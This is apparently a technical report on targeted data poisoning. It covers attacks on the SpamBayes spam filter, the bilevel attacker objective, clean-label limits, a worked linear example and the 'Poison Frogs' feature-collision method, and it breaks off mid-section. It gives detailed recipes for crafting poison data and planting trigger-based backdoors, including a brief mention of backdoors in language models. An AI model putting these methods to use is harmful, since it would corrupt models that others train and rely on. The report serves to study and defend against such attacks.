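# Targeted data poisoning: making a model fail on chosen inputs, with backdoor attacks as a special case

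## Background: poisoning a spam filter to block all mail or one email

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that a machine-learning model someone else trains on them makes mistakes that suit the attacker. In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker wants more mistakes on ordinary inputs in general. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants mistakes on a chosen set of inputs, and usually wants the model to behave normally on all others so that nobody notices. The chosen set can be as small as one email or photograph, but it can also be very large. For example, a backdoor attack can make a model fail on every image that carries a certain sticker.

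*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an early experiment that tried both kinds of poisoning on the same model, SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter with over 700,000 downloads. One attack made the filter block legitimate mail of every sort, leaving its owner little reason to keep using it. The other made it block one particular message that the victim was due to receive. Spammers have a motive for the general attack, since people who give up on their filter see the advertisements again. For the targeted attack, the paper gives the example of a company bidding for a contract, which might want to stop its rivals' bids from arriving.

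SpamBayes learns from a training set of emails, each labelled as spam or "ham", the filter-writers' word for legitimate mail. After training, the filter labels emails it has not seen before, which are called test inputs. Nelson and colleagues assumed an organisation that pools everyone's incoming mail and retrains the filter periodically, perhaps weekly, because spam keeps changing. Anyone who can send that organisation an email can therefore add an example to its training set. They also assumed that the attacker can write the body of an email but not its headers, and that every attack email enters the training set labelled as spam. The restriction on labels barely limits the attacker in attacks of this type, because the attack emails are spam and someone sorting the mail by hand would give them the same label.

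### How the filter scores an email

The scoring rule comes from a 2003 article by Robinson, in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*. For each word w the filter works out b(w), the share of spam emails that contain the word, and g(w), the share of ham emails that contain it. (Strictly these are tokens, since the filter also counts pieces of headers and web links.) The raw score of the word is

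p(w) = b(w) / (b(w) + g(w)).

A score near 1 means the word appears mostly in spam, and a score near 0 means it appears mostly in ham. Because the rule uses shares rather than counts, an inbox with nine spam emails for every ham email does not make every word look like spam.

Rare words need a correction. If a word has appeared in exactly one email, and that email was spam, its raw score is 1, which is far more confidence than one email can justify. Robinson's smoothed score is

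f(w) = (s·x + n·p(w)) / (s + n),

where n is the number of training emails that contain the word, x is the score assumed for a word nobody has seen yet, and s is the weight of that assumption. SpamBayes sets x to 0.5 and s to 1 by default. An unseen word thus scores 0.5, which is no evidence either way, and the score moves towards p(w) as emails accumulate.

The filter scores a whole email using at most 150 of its words, those with scores f(w) furthest from 0.5, and ignores any word that scores between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines the word scores by Fisher's method, a standard statistical test for combining many probabilities, into a number H that is close to 0 when many of the words are strongly typical of ham. The same calculation on 1 − f(w) gives a number S that is close to 0 when many of the words are strongly typical of spam. The email's score is (1 + H − S)/2, which runs from 0 to 1. The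 filter labels the email ham if the score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise. An email with strong evidence in both directions, such as a friend's message that forwards spam to discuss it, scores near 0.5.

SpamBayes' *Background Reading* says people usually agree that messages marked unsure are hard to classify. But the label matters to an attacker because some email programs move unsure mail into a separate folder that the user opens only occasionally. Nelson and colleagues consider marking ham as unsure nearly as bad for the user as marking it as spam.

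This counting fits the general description of training in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006). A loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is, and it is zero when the prediction matches the label. Training means picking, from all the available models, the one with the smallest total loss over the training set. The hope is that future inputs will resemble the training set, so that the chosen model will also do well on them.

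Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, a doctoral thesis, derived the SpamBayes word scores from such a minimisation. Give a word a candidate score q. Every spam email that contains the word adds a loss of −log q, every ham email that contains it adds −log(1 − q), and a penalty term pulls q towards 0.5 while data are scarce. The total is smallest when q equals the smoothed score above, exactly so if the inbox holds as much spam as ham and approximately otherwise. (Nelson could not find a full probability model of email that would justify this particular loss, so it may not be a good one to use. The minimisation works regardless.)

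An attack email that contains the word and enters the training set labelled as spam adds another −log q to the sum, which raises the best q. The filter still minimises its loss correctly, but the attacker has written part of its training set.

### A whole dictionary, or the words of one message

The poison set, P, is the set of emails that the attacker adds to the training data. The target set, T, is the set of emails on which the attacker wants the filter to fail. The two sets don't overlap here, because the attacker writes the emails in P, while people who don't know about the attack write those in T. The poison budget is the number or share of training examples that the attacker may add.

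In the dictionary attack, T is all legitimate mail. The attacker knows only the language of the victim's emails, so he fills each attack email with an entire English dictionary. Nelson and colleagues used the 98,568 words of the GNU Aspell spelling dictionary. They also built a version from the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of postings to Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, because real mail contains slang and misspellings that the dictionary lacks.

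Suppose an inbox holds 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham emails, and the word "tender" appears in 50 of the ham emails and 5 of the spam. Its smoothed score is about 0.10, which is good evidence of ham. If an attacker adds 101 dictionary emails as spam, the word appears in 106 of 5,101 spam emails, and its score rises to about 0.67. A very common word that appears in 80% of ham and 60% of spam scores about 0.43 both before and after the attack, and the filter ignores it anyway. The attack mainly affects less common words, which had provided most of the evidence that an email was ham.

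The focused attack works the same way, but T contains only one email. The attacker sends spam containing words likely to appear in that email. In the contract example, these would be the names of the competing companies, their products and their employees. Bids often follow a template, which makes the words easier to guess. A company name that has never appeared in the inbox starts with a score of 0.5 and has no effect on the filter's decisions. After it has appeared in 100 attack emails, its score is 0.995. The scores of words the attacker failed to guess fall slightly, because the attack emails increase the total amount of spam and so reduce the share that contains those words. When Nelson and colleagues plotted the word scores of three target emails before and after an attack, the scores of guessed words rose much more than the others fell, so an attacker can succeed without guessing every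 word.

The paper also argues that the two attacks are the same attack carried out with different knowledge. It represents the attacker's knowledge as a probability, for each word, that the next legitimate email will contain it. Adding a word to the attack email doesn't change the scores of other words, and raising a word's score never lowers a message's score. Adding words therefore never weakens the attack, so the best attack email contains every word that might appear. For an attacker who knows nothing, this means the whole language, which a dictionary approximates. If the attacker knows the target email exactly, using only its words works as well as using the whole language, and the attack email can be far shorter and need not disturb other mail.

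### How well the attacks worked

The experiments used a public collection of 92,189 emails, 52,790 of them spam, that the Text Retrieval Conference released in 2005. The collection builds on emails from the company Enron. Two measurements matter for these attacks. Clean accuracy is the poisoned model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that produce the wrong output the attacker wanted.

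Nelson and colleagues tested the dictionary attack on a filter with 10,000 training emails, half of them spam. With 101 attack emails, about 1% of the training set, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of ham. The Aspell version did less harm. An idealised attack whose emails contain every possible word soon made the filter mark all ham as spam. The 1% figure somewhat understates the amount of poison, because dictionary emails are very long. 204 attack emails contained between six and seven times as many words as all the original mail combined.

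They tested the focused attack with 5,000 emails, half of them spam, and separately attacked 20 legitimate emails picked at random. The attacker had a fixed probability of guessing each word in the target email. With 300 attack emails and 30% of the words guessed, the label changed for 60% of the targets, and the paper puts the success rate of a well-informed attacker at 90%. The paper describes the 300 emails as 16% of the original training mail, but 300 is 6% of 5,000. With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

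*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) reported further runs of both attacks, with inboxes of about 1,000 emails and roughly ten attack emails (1%). Each focused-attack row is an average over 35 attacks.

| Poison in the training set | Emails tested | Marked ham | Marked unsure | Marked spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ordinary ham | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Aspell dictionary | ordinary ham | 66% | 23% | 12% |
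| Usenet dictionary | ordinary ham | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every possible word | ordinary ham | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |
| Focused, 10% of words guessed | the target | 78% | 22% | 0.0% |
| Focused, 30% guessed | the target | 30% | 65% | 5.2% |
| Focused, 50% guessed | the target | 5.8% | 71% | 23% |
| Focused, 90% guessed | the target | 0.0% | 21% | 79% |
| Focused, 100% guessed | the target | 0.0% | 14% | 86% |

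The attack's success rate depends heavily on what counts as success. An attacker who has guessed half the words succeeds 94% of the time if "unsure" counts, but only 23% of the time if the email has to land in the spam folder. The later results are also hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. In 2010, an attacker with half the words and a budget of 1% kept 94% of targets from being marked ham. In 2008, an attacker with half the words and a larger share of the inbox, 100 emails in 5,000, did so for only 32%. The inboxes differed in size, but word scores depend mainly on proportions, so size alone does not obviously explain the gap. It seems safest to conclude that the attack works and improves steadily with better guesses, and to put less weight on any single percentage.

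The dictionary attack is meant to lower clean accuracy. The focused attack should leave it unchanged, but the evidence for this is less direct because the published focused results give only the target's label. The evidence comes from the same researchers' tests of a defence called Reject On Negative Impact. It trains small filters with and without each candidate email, compares their mistakes on a set of quiz emails, and rejects the candidate if it causes too many extra mistakes. In the 2010 tests, the defence caught every dictionary email. It caught 7% of the focused emails when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker had guessed them all. Even in that last case, the target still went to spam or unsure 79% of the time with the defence running. Barreno and colleagues think the defence likely misses focused emails because the future email under attack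 may resemble nothing in the quiz set. Most focused emails, taken one at a time, evidently do too little damage to ordinary mail for the test to detect. The defence did not measure the combined effect of a whole poison set.

### Targeted or indiscriminate, at training time or at test time

The terms "targeted" and "indiscriminate" in this literature come from a classification that the same Berkeley group published in 2006 and revised in 2010. It sorts attacks on learning systems by three separate properties.

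One property is the attacker's influence. A causative attack changes the training data, and so changes the model. An exploratory attack leaves the model alone and looks for inputs that it already gets wrong. Later papers usually call causative attacks poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, for example, uses the term for injecting crafted examples into training data. The older trick of padding a spam email with innocent words to get it past a filter is exploratory, because it changes only the test input. The focused attack instead changes the training data and leaves the target email as its sender wrote it.

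This distinction can be less clear with real spam, because a padded email that arrives today may be in the training set next week. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a forerunner of the dictionary attack from 2004. Stern, Mason and Shepherd of Dalhousie University added common English words to the spam they used to both train and test a filter. The filter's precision, the share of the messages it labeled as spam that were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

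Attacks also differ in the harm they do. An integrity attack gets something bad through, such as a spam email into the inbox. An availability attack blocks something good, as both attacks on SpamBayes do. Targeted poisoning can do either. In one of the 2010 paper's hypothetical cases, a spammer who plans to send a particular sales pitch first sends harmless messages made of the same words in a different order. If the filter learns those messages as ham, the pitch will look like ham too. Unlike the focused attack, this one needs poison that is labeled ham in the training set.

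The remaining property is specificity, which separates targeted from indiscriminate attacks. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues described it as a continuous spectrum, with "a particular point or a small set of points" at the targeted end and a very general class of points at the other. In the 2010 version, a targeted attack concentrates the defender's losses on a small number of inputs, and an indiscriminate attack spreads them over a broad range. These papers use "indiscriminate" for two different goals. A spammer with many variants of one advertisement may be content if any variant gets through, while the sender of dictionary emails wants errors on as much legitimate mail as possible. Only the second goal matches indiscriminate poisoning as defined above.

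The group also describes targets of different sizes. The target is a point or a small set of points in the 2006 paper, "one particular type of email" in the 2008 SpamBayes paper, and a particular instance in the 2010 paper. A type of email, such as every message about a certain tender, could include thousands of inputs, and none of the three papers sets a size above which an attack no longer counts as targeted.

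## The targeted objective and its constraints

The same optimisation problem describes an attack on one email and an attack on thousands, because the target set is given and can be any size. The victim picks the model that best fits the training data, and the attacker picks the poison that makes this model do as badly as possible on the target set. The attacker's success depends on the model the victim trains, so he has to solve the victim's problem as part of his own. Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem.

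### The attacker's problem, term by term

Write D for the clean training data. D, the poison set P and the target set T all consist of pairs (x, y), an input and its label. The symbol θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and ℓ(θ; x, y) is the model's loss on one example. The attacker's problem is to

choose P to maximise (1/|T|) · Σ ℓ(θ(P); x, y), summing over the examples in T,

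where θ(P) is the θ that minimises Σ ℓ(θ; x, y) + λ‖θ‖², summing over the examples in D and P together.

The attacker solves the outer problem, maximising the average loss over the |T| examples in the target set T. The victim solves the inner problem, which is ordinary training. The term λ‖θ‖² is a constant λ times the sum of the squared parameters. Many training methods include such a penalty to keep the parameters small when the data give little reason for large ones, much as SpamBayes pulls the score of a rare word towards 0.5. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, note that the penalty belongs only in the inner problem, since it is part of how the victim trains and does not measure whether the attack succeeded.

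P appears only in the inner problem and T only in the outer one. The attacker can therefore affect the loss on T only through the parameters, which depend on P in a complicated way. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) attributes the difficulty of the problem to this indirect dependence.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* that the choice of T determines which type of attack the formula describes. The attack is indiscriminate if T is a representative sample of ordinary data and targeted if T is a specific subset of inputs. Their models predict a number instead of a class, but the formula is the same. Costa and colleagues study the indiscriminate case and use the clean training data as T.

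For simple models, the attacker can get rid of the inner problem. If the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, the penalty guarantees that exactly one θ is best, and the derivatives of the training loss are zero there. The attacker can therefore replace "θ minimises the training loss" with "the derivatives are zero", which leaves a problem with one level. Even so, Costa and colleagues, who found damaging attacks on most of the eight datasets they tried, report that it remains difficult to prove an attack the best possible. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, attacked a linear model with 100 training points. Within an hour, their solver could prove an attack optimal only if the attacker changed at most five labels.

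Deep networks are harder still, because many parameter settings fit the training data about equally well. Which one the victim gets depends partly on the random starting values and the order of the data. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, consider this uncertainty a major obstacle to poisoning deep networks. Attacks on such networks solve the bilevel problem only approximately. Sosnin and colleagues fix the starting values and data order to avoid this uncertainty, so their guarantees hold for one particular training run.

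### Limits on the poison

The formula as written places no limits on P. Sosnin and colleagues state those limits separately from the attacker's objective. The attacker may alter at most n training examples, changing each input feature by at most ε and the label by at most ν. The attacker can change only labels if ε = 0, and only inputs if ν = 0. Sosnin and colleagues also consider an attacker who can replace up to n examples with any points from a bounded region.

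Papers differ on whether the attacker adds examples or replaces them. Costa and colleagues add poison to the clean data, while He and colleagues let the attacker overwrite part of the training set. Overwriting also removes some clean examples, so the same budget can mean somewhat different things in different papers.

Limiting the number of poison examples does little to constrain an attacker unless their size is also limited. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a single poison example can, with high probability, plant a backdoor in a linear classifier. The attacker has to know the size of the training set, the training method and a few general bounds, but no individual training example. The attacker picks a random direction and places one very large point along it. The proof generally requires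 a larger point when there are more clean examples, though much smaller points sufficed on real datasets. Peinemann and colleagues explicitly leave aside whether a filter would catch such a point, and an ordinary filter might. Koh and colleagues consider it essential to filter out points far from the centre of their class, because otherwise an attacker can change a model arbitrarily.

In image experiments, the size limit is usually a maximum change per pixel. He et al. set this limit at 16, 8 or 4 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, and changes this small are hard to see.

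Labels are often outside the attacker's control, as they were for the spam filter. Poison is clean-label if its labels still look correct to a human checker. This requires a small ε as well as ν = 0, because a picture of a dog that the attacker has redrawn as a cat would keep the label "dog" and look wrong. Whether poison is inconspicuous also depends on who is checking. Koh and colleagues designed their poison to get past automatic filters, and a human expert might well notice that its labels are wrong. They add that clean-label poison can fool an expert but stand out statistically.

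All of these are hard limits that every permitted P must satisfy. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues prefer a soft limit, adding the risk of detection to the attacker's objective so that he can accept less damage for a lower risk. This seems closer to how a real attacker would think, but he then has to quantify the risk, and they acknowledge that there is no general agreement on how to define it.

### Keeping clean accuracy

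The limits above restrict what the attacker may do. A targeted attacker usually also wants the trained model to keep its clean accuracy, and papers handle this goal in several ways.

Preserving the model's overall accuracy can be a hard constraint. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning research, describes a user who pays an outside firm to train a model and then checks its accuracy on held-out examples. A malicious firm has to pass that check or the user will reject the model. (The firm controls the whole training process, so it can do more than poison the data.) An indiscriminate attack makes no sense in this setting because it aims to lower the accuracy that the user checks.

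The requirement to preserve accuracy on ordinary inputs can also be a penalty, so that the attacker gives up some success on T if the harm to those inputs is too great, or the objective can omit it. He et al. describe a targeted attacker who wants to misclassify photographs of one person while preserving accuracy on everything else, but their formula includes only the loss on the photographs. They rely on the poison being too sparse and too faint to do much other harm. That is often reasonable, but the formula doesn't ensure it, so clean accuracy has to be measured after the attack.

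### The true label or the attacker's label

Maximising the loss on the true labels produces mistakes without specifying which ones. This was enough while researchers studied only two-class models. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues, 2017) extended the problem to any number of classes and distinguished error-generic attackers, who accept any wrong label, from error-specific attackers, who want a particular wrong label. This report calls that particular label the attacker's label.

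For the error-specific goal, the attacker replaces the labels of his examples with the ones he wants and minimises the loss on the result. He minimises the loss instead of maximising it because, with the new labels, a low loss means that the model gives the answers he chose.

This is a stricter goal when there are more than two classes. An attacker who gets his chosen label has also caused an error, but an error can produce some other label. Suppose a poisoned model, given a stop sign, assigns a probability of 20% to "stop", 70% to "yield" and 10% to "speed limit". The error-generic attacker has succeeded, but an attacker who wanted "speed limit" has failed.

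With two classes, every mistake produces the attacker's label, but maximising the loss on the true labels and minimising the loss on the attacker's labels can still favour different poison if T contains several inputs. Suppose T contains two inputs and the loss is the usual logarithmic one, −ln of the probability that the model gives to the label. One poison set leaves the true labels with probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.9, which flips one target. Another leaves them with 0.4 and 0.4, which flips both. The average loss on the true labels is 4.66 for the first set and 0.92 for the second, so an attacker who maximises it will flip only one target. The average loss on the attacker's labels is 1.15 and 0.51, so an attacker who minimises it will flip both. The loss is unbounded, so maximising it can favour very confident errors on a few inputs over errors on more of them.

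Some researchers who study test-time attacks use "targeted" for any attack that aims at a particular wrong label. Muñoz-González and colleagues use it only for attacks on particular inputs, as this report does. Under this definition, an attack that makes a model label every road sign as a speed limit is error-specific but indiscriminate.

Relabelling also gives the attacker a way to protect clean accuracy. Muñoz-González and colleagues note that some of the labels he "chooses" can be the true ones. He changes the labels of the target inputs, leaves the rest alone, and minimises the loss on all of them at once. Cinà and colleagues restate this as two separate terms:

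minimise L(V, θ(P)) + L(V_t, θ(P)).

V is a set of ordinary validation examples, kept out of training to test the model, and L(V, θ(P)) is the poisoned model's loss on them. V_t contains the target examples. The inner problem is the same as before. The attacker starts with a given set of poison examples and optimises the changes to them within the permitted limits. The formula only makes sense if the examples in V_t carry the attacker's labels, because minimising the second term with the true labels would make the model more accurate on the targets.

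The result can depend on whether the target and the ordinary examples share one loss term or have separate terms. Suppose L is an average and the attacker has one target and 999 ordinary examples. With one term, the target contributes a thousandth of the loss, so the attacker might do best by ignoring it. With separate terms, the target counts as much as all the ordinary examples together. Neither formula includes a weight for adjusting this balance.

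### Where the target set comes from

The attacker has to compute the outer loss before the victim trains the model, so he needs some examples of T in advance. He picks them once and then varies only the poison. (*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a 2026 survey, makes the same point: its formulation treats the target examples as fixed and has separate limits for the number of poison points and the size of their changes.)

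Sometimes the attacker has the exact file that the victim will feed to the model. In their targeted attacks, He and colleagues take an image from the test set, design the poison around it, and check whether the trained model misclassifies that image. Cinà and colleagues warn against expecting such attacks to work on other inputs, even of the same class.

The attacker often can't know the exact input. If the target is a road sign, for example, he doesn't control the angle or lighting of the camera's image. In the formulation of Muñoz-González and colleagues, he therefore optimises the attack on validation examples and hopes it carries over to the inputs the model later receives. If he also lacks the victim's data or model, he trains a surrogate model and computes the loss on that.

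T can also come from the training data. In the backdoor attack of He and colleagues, T is the "victim set", which consists of training images from one class. The attacker adds the trigger to these images when computing the loss. To measure success, He and colleagues use triggered test images of the same class. The examples in T are a sample of the inputs the attacker cares about. An attack that works on the sample may do worse on other inputs, so success should be measured on inputs the attacker did not use.

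T need not be part of P, even when both come from the training data. In the same backdoor attack, T comes from the class the attacker wants misclassified, and P comes from the class whose label he wants the model to give. If he wants dogs classified as cats, T contains images of dogs, and P contains altered images of cats that keep the label "cat". *Pick Your Poison* (2026), which concerns backdoors in language models, also separates the two sets. It fixes the trigger, the wanted behaviour and the number of poison examples, and studies which examples the attacker should use. It measures the attack success rate on triggered inputs in a held-out T.

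The attacker knows T because he chose it, but the defender usually doesn't know it. Koh and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants a fake-news classifier to accept every page from a certain website. The defender would have to guess the website before testing for the attack.

### Why training loss can't replace the loss on T

Indiscriminate attacks can avoid the bilevel problem by replacing the loss on test inputs with the loss on the training data, a shortcut that Steinhardt, Koh and Liang introduced in 2017 and Koh and colleagues later improved. The argument for it has two steps, where ε now means the number of poison examples divided by the number of clean ones.

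- The average loss on test inputs is approximately the average loss on D. This holds if the test inputs come from the same distribution as D, D is large, and the penalty keeps the model from fitting quirks of the training data.
- The average loss on D is at most the average loss on D plus ε times the average loss on P, because a loss is never negative. That sum equals (1 + ε) times the average loss on D and P together.

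The attacker can then maximise the training loss on D and P, the same quantity the victim minimises. When the loss is convex, this is a much easier problem. The attacker repeatedly finds the permitted point on which the current model has the highest loss, adds it to the poison, and updates the model.

The second step is a weak point even for indiscriminate attacks. It gives an upper limit on the clean loss, and raising that limit does not always raise the loss. The attacker may produce poison that the model fits badly while still fitting the clean data well. Koh and colleagues saw this on a set of Enron emails with 3% poison. Test error was 3% without poison, and a filter that removes training examples with a high loss held the original attack to 10%. When they required the poison to have a low loss under a set of parameters with high test error, the attack reached 23.7% even against the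 most effective filter they tried.

The first step fails for targeted attacks. T does not come from the same distribution as D, so the attacker can infer little about the loss on T from a low average loss on D. A successful targeted attack keeps the loss on ordinary inputs low, but the shortcut is a search for poison that raises it. The attacker's objective also no longer includes T, so he would compute the same poison whichever email or photograph he wanted to attack.

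A targeted attacker therefore has to keep the loss on T in the problem and accept the extra computation. Koh and colleagues describe two attacks that do so. One changes each poison point in small steps along the gradient of the test loss, the direction that raises the loss most. In the other, the attacker chooses parameters for the victim to learn and searches for poison that makes them optimal. Neither requires assumptions about where the test inputs come from, so both should handle targeted attacks without modification, although the paper's experiments are all indiscriminate.

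### A worked example with two features

The following example can be solved by hand. A linear model gives each input (u, s) a score of w1·u + w2·s and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. There are n = 1,000 clean training points. Each has s = 0 and either u = 1 or u = −1, and its label is u. Training minimises the sum of squared errors plus λ(w1² + w2²), with λ = 10.

The attacker wants an input with u = −1 and s = 1 to get the label +1. He adds m poison points with exactly those features and the label +1. Training then minimises

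1,000(w1 − 1)² + m(w2 − w1 − 1)² + 10(w1² + w2²).

Without poison, w2 is 0 because s is 0 in every training point, and the model correctly labels the target −1. The table shows the effects of different kinds of poison. The "mislabelled" points have u = −1, s = 0 and the label +1.

| Poison | w1 | w2 | Score of the target | Clean points correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.990 | 0 | −0.990 | all |
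| 9 points with s = 1 | 0.981 | 0.938 | −0.043 | all |
| 10 points with s = 1 | 0.980 | 0.990 | +0.010 | all |
| 10 mislabelled points with s = 0 | 0.971 | 0 | −0.971 | all |
| 1,001 mislabelled points with s = 0 | −0.0005 | 0 | +0.0005 | none |

The target flips with ten poison points but not with nine. With ten, the average squared error on the target's true label rises from 0.0001 to 1.02, while the error on the clean points rises only from 0.0001 to 0.0004. The model stays accurate on clean points even though the attacker's objective had no term for clean accuracy, because almost all the change went into a weight that clean inputs do not use.

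The general condition follows from looking at the tipping point, where the target's score is exactly 0 and so w1 = w2. Each poison point then has an error of −1. Setting the derivative with respect to w2 to zero gives m = λ·w2. Doing the same for w1 gives n(w1 − 1) + m + λ·w1 = 0. Together these give w1 = w2 = n/(n + 2λ), so the attack succeeds when

m > λn/(n + 2λ).

Here the right-hand side is 9.8. It never exceeds λ, however large n grows, so ten poisoned points would still be enough with a million clean ones. The poison only has to overcome the penalty on w2, since no clean data counteract it. But if the victim minimises the average error instead of the sum, and keeps the same penalty as the dataset grows, λ is effectively proportional to n. The attacker then needs a roughly constant share of the training set.

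The attacker needs more poison points when clean examples also use s. Suppose the training data also include c clean points with u = −1, s = 1 and the correct label −1. At the threshold, each one cancels one poison point, so the condition becomes m > c + λn/(n + 2λ). With 50 such clean points, the attacker needs 60 poison points. The attack takes the fewest poison points when it uses a feature that ordinary data rarely or never contain, such as a company name that has not appeared in the inbox before.

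Flipping all the clean points takes far more poison. With k mislabelled points at s = 0, w1 is (n − k)/(n + k + λ), which is negative only if k is greater than n, the number of clean points. The attacker therefore needs 1,001 mislabelled points. He would need just as many to flip a single input with u = −1 and s = 0, because its features don't distinguish it from the clean points, and he would lose clean accuracy too.

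Deep networks show a similar gap. Koh and colleagues explain that an indiscriminate attacker has to change the model's predictions on much of the data, while a targeted attacker has to change only a few. A study by He and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and limited changes to 8 steps per pixel. One of their indiscriminate attacks altered half of the training images and lowered accuracy only from 94.8% to 90.1%. Their targeted attack altered 1% of the images and made the model give one chosen image the attacker's label 48% of the time.

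The example also shows how the training-loss shortcut can fail. The training loss, including the penalty, is 29.6 with the ten points that flip the target's label and 49.1 with ten mislabelled points at s = 0. An attacker who maximises the training loss would therefore choose the points at s = 0, even though they leave the target's label unchanged.

All of these counts apply when u and s are at most 1 in absolute value. If the attacker may use larger values, one poison point with u = −1, s = 4 and the label +1 is enough to flip an input with u = −1 and s = 4. One point with u = −1,001, s = 0 and the label +1 flips every clean point. The attacker can also leave w1 unchanged. Ten poison points with u = 0, s = 1 and the label +1 keep w1 at 0.990 and raise w2 to 0.5, which flips an input with u = −1 and s = 2. The model's behavior on clean inputs does not change. Peinemann and colleagues prove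 the general result for linear models, that poison along a direction the clean data do not use leaves every prediction on clean inputs unchanged.

If s is a feature peculiar to one input, such as a name that occurs in a single email, the attack has a single target. If s is something the attacker can add to any input, such as a sticker, it is a trigger and the attack is a backdoor. T then includes every input that has u = −1 and carries the trigger, and the same ten poison points flip all of them. (Inputs with u = 1 already get the label +1, and the trigger raises their score further.) The algebra is the same for both attacks, and Cinà and colleagues likewise use one formula, except that the target examples carry the trigger in the backdoor version. They nevertheless classify backdoors separately from targeted poisoning, whereas Koh and colleagues call a backdoor a kind of targeted attack.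 In practice, a backdoor attacker also has to alter the input at test time.

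## One image and a fixed feature extractor: feature collision

In the worked example, every poison point had exactly the target's features and the attacker's label. An attacker who wants a model to classify one photograph of a fish as a dog could do the same by adding that photograph to the training data with the label "dog", but anyone who looked at it would see that the label was wrong. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, avoided this problem by slightly changing a photograph of a dog. It still looked like a dog to people, but a neural network represented it almost exactly as it represented the fish.

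Shafahi and colleagues introduced the term "clean-label" for such attacks. The attacker could post the image online and wait for a web scraper to collect it. An honest labeller would then give it the label the attacker wants.

### What a fixed extractor changes

An image classifier of this kind is a network of many layers. The last layer gives each class a score, a weighted sum of the layer's inputs. The earlier layers make up the feature extractor, which turns an image x into a list of numbers f(x), called its features. InceptionV3, a network trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, produces 2,048 features for each image. They describe the content of the image more than its exact pixels.

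People with few training images often take an extractor that someone else has trained, keep it fixed, and train only a new last layer, which is a common form of transfer learning. Popular extractors are public, so Shafahi and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the extractor exactly but has not seen the victim's training images.

With the extractor fixed, the victim trains a linear model on features, so the inner half of the bilevel problem is convex. But the attacker doesn't have to solve it or train anything. He only needs a poison image p with the same features as the target t. The last layer receives only features, so it gives p and t the same scores whatever its weights are. The loss on p with the label "dog" therefore equals the loss on t with that label, which is the loss the attacker wants to make small. Because p is in the training set labeled "dog", the victim makes this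 loss small in the course of ordinary training.

The poison's features do not have to match the target's exactly. With two classes, the last layer's decision boundary is the flat surface in feature space where the two scores are equal. If the trained model puts the poison on the dog side, and the target is closer to the poison than the boundary is, then the target is on the dog side too. The attack can therefore fail if the two images' features are too far apart or if the trained model does not classify the poison as a dog.

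### Making the poison image

The attacker picks a base image b from the class he wants the model to give, here a dog, and looks for

p = the image x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

The first term is the squared distance between the image and the target in feature space. The second is the squared distance between the image and the base in pixels, and β sets how much a visible change counts against the attacker. Starting from x = b, he alternates two steps:

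1. Change the pixels a little in the direction that reduces the feature distance fastest: x̂ = x − λ∇‖f(x) − f(t)‖², where λ is the step size.
2. Pull the result back towards the base image: x = (x̂ + λβb)/(1 + λβ). If λβ is 0.1, this moves every pixel one eleventh of the way back.

The method works because a deep network is so nonlinear that small changes to many pixels can change its features a lot. A model trained on clean data would classify the poison as a fish. When the poison is added to the training set with the label "dog", training turns the decision boundary until the poison is on the dog side. The target is close to the poison in feature space but isn't in the training set, so training doesn't directly penalize the model for putting the target on the dog side too.

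### One poison image among 1,801

Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on a classifier that used InceptionV3 to tell dogs from fish, with 900 clean training images of each. They targeted each of 1,099 test images in turn, adding one poison image made from the opposite class and training the last layer from random starting weights. All 1,099 attacks succeeded, and the median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%. Clean accuracy, originally 99.5%, fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and by at most 0.4. An earlier attack by Koh and Liang, based on estimates of how each training example influences a prediction, had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task.

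The attack also kept its 100% success rate when a hard limit of 2 brightness steps per pixel replaced the penalty.

The poison turned the decision boundary by an average of 23 degrees with only a small loss of accuracy. Something similar probably happened here as in the worked example, where ten poison points turned the boundary by about 45 degrees without changing any clean prediction.

Shafahi and colleagues point out that a perfect success rate is unusual. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit every label, including the poison's. All 100 attacks still succeeded when they added 900 cat images as a third class. Success rates were much lower in later tests on other tasks, with the extractor still known and fixed. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) measured 22% on CIFAR-10 with 25 poison images among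 2,500 and each pixel changed by at most 8 steps.

### When every layer keeps training

Shafahi and colleagues also attacked a small CIFAR-10 network that had been trained on clean data and classified 74.5% of test images correctly. They retrained all its layers for ten passes through the data with the poison included.

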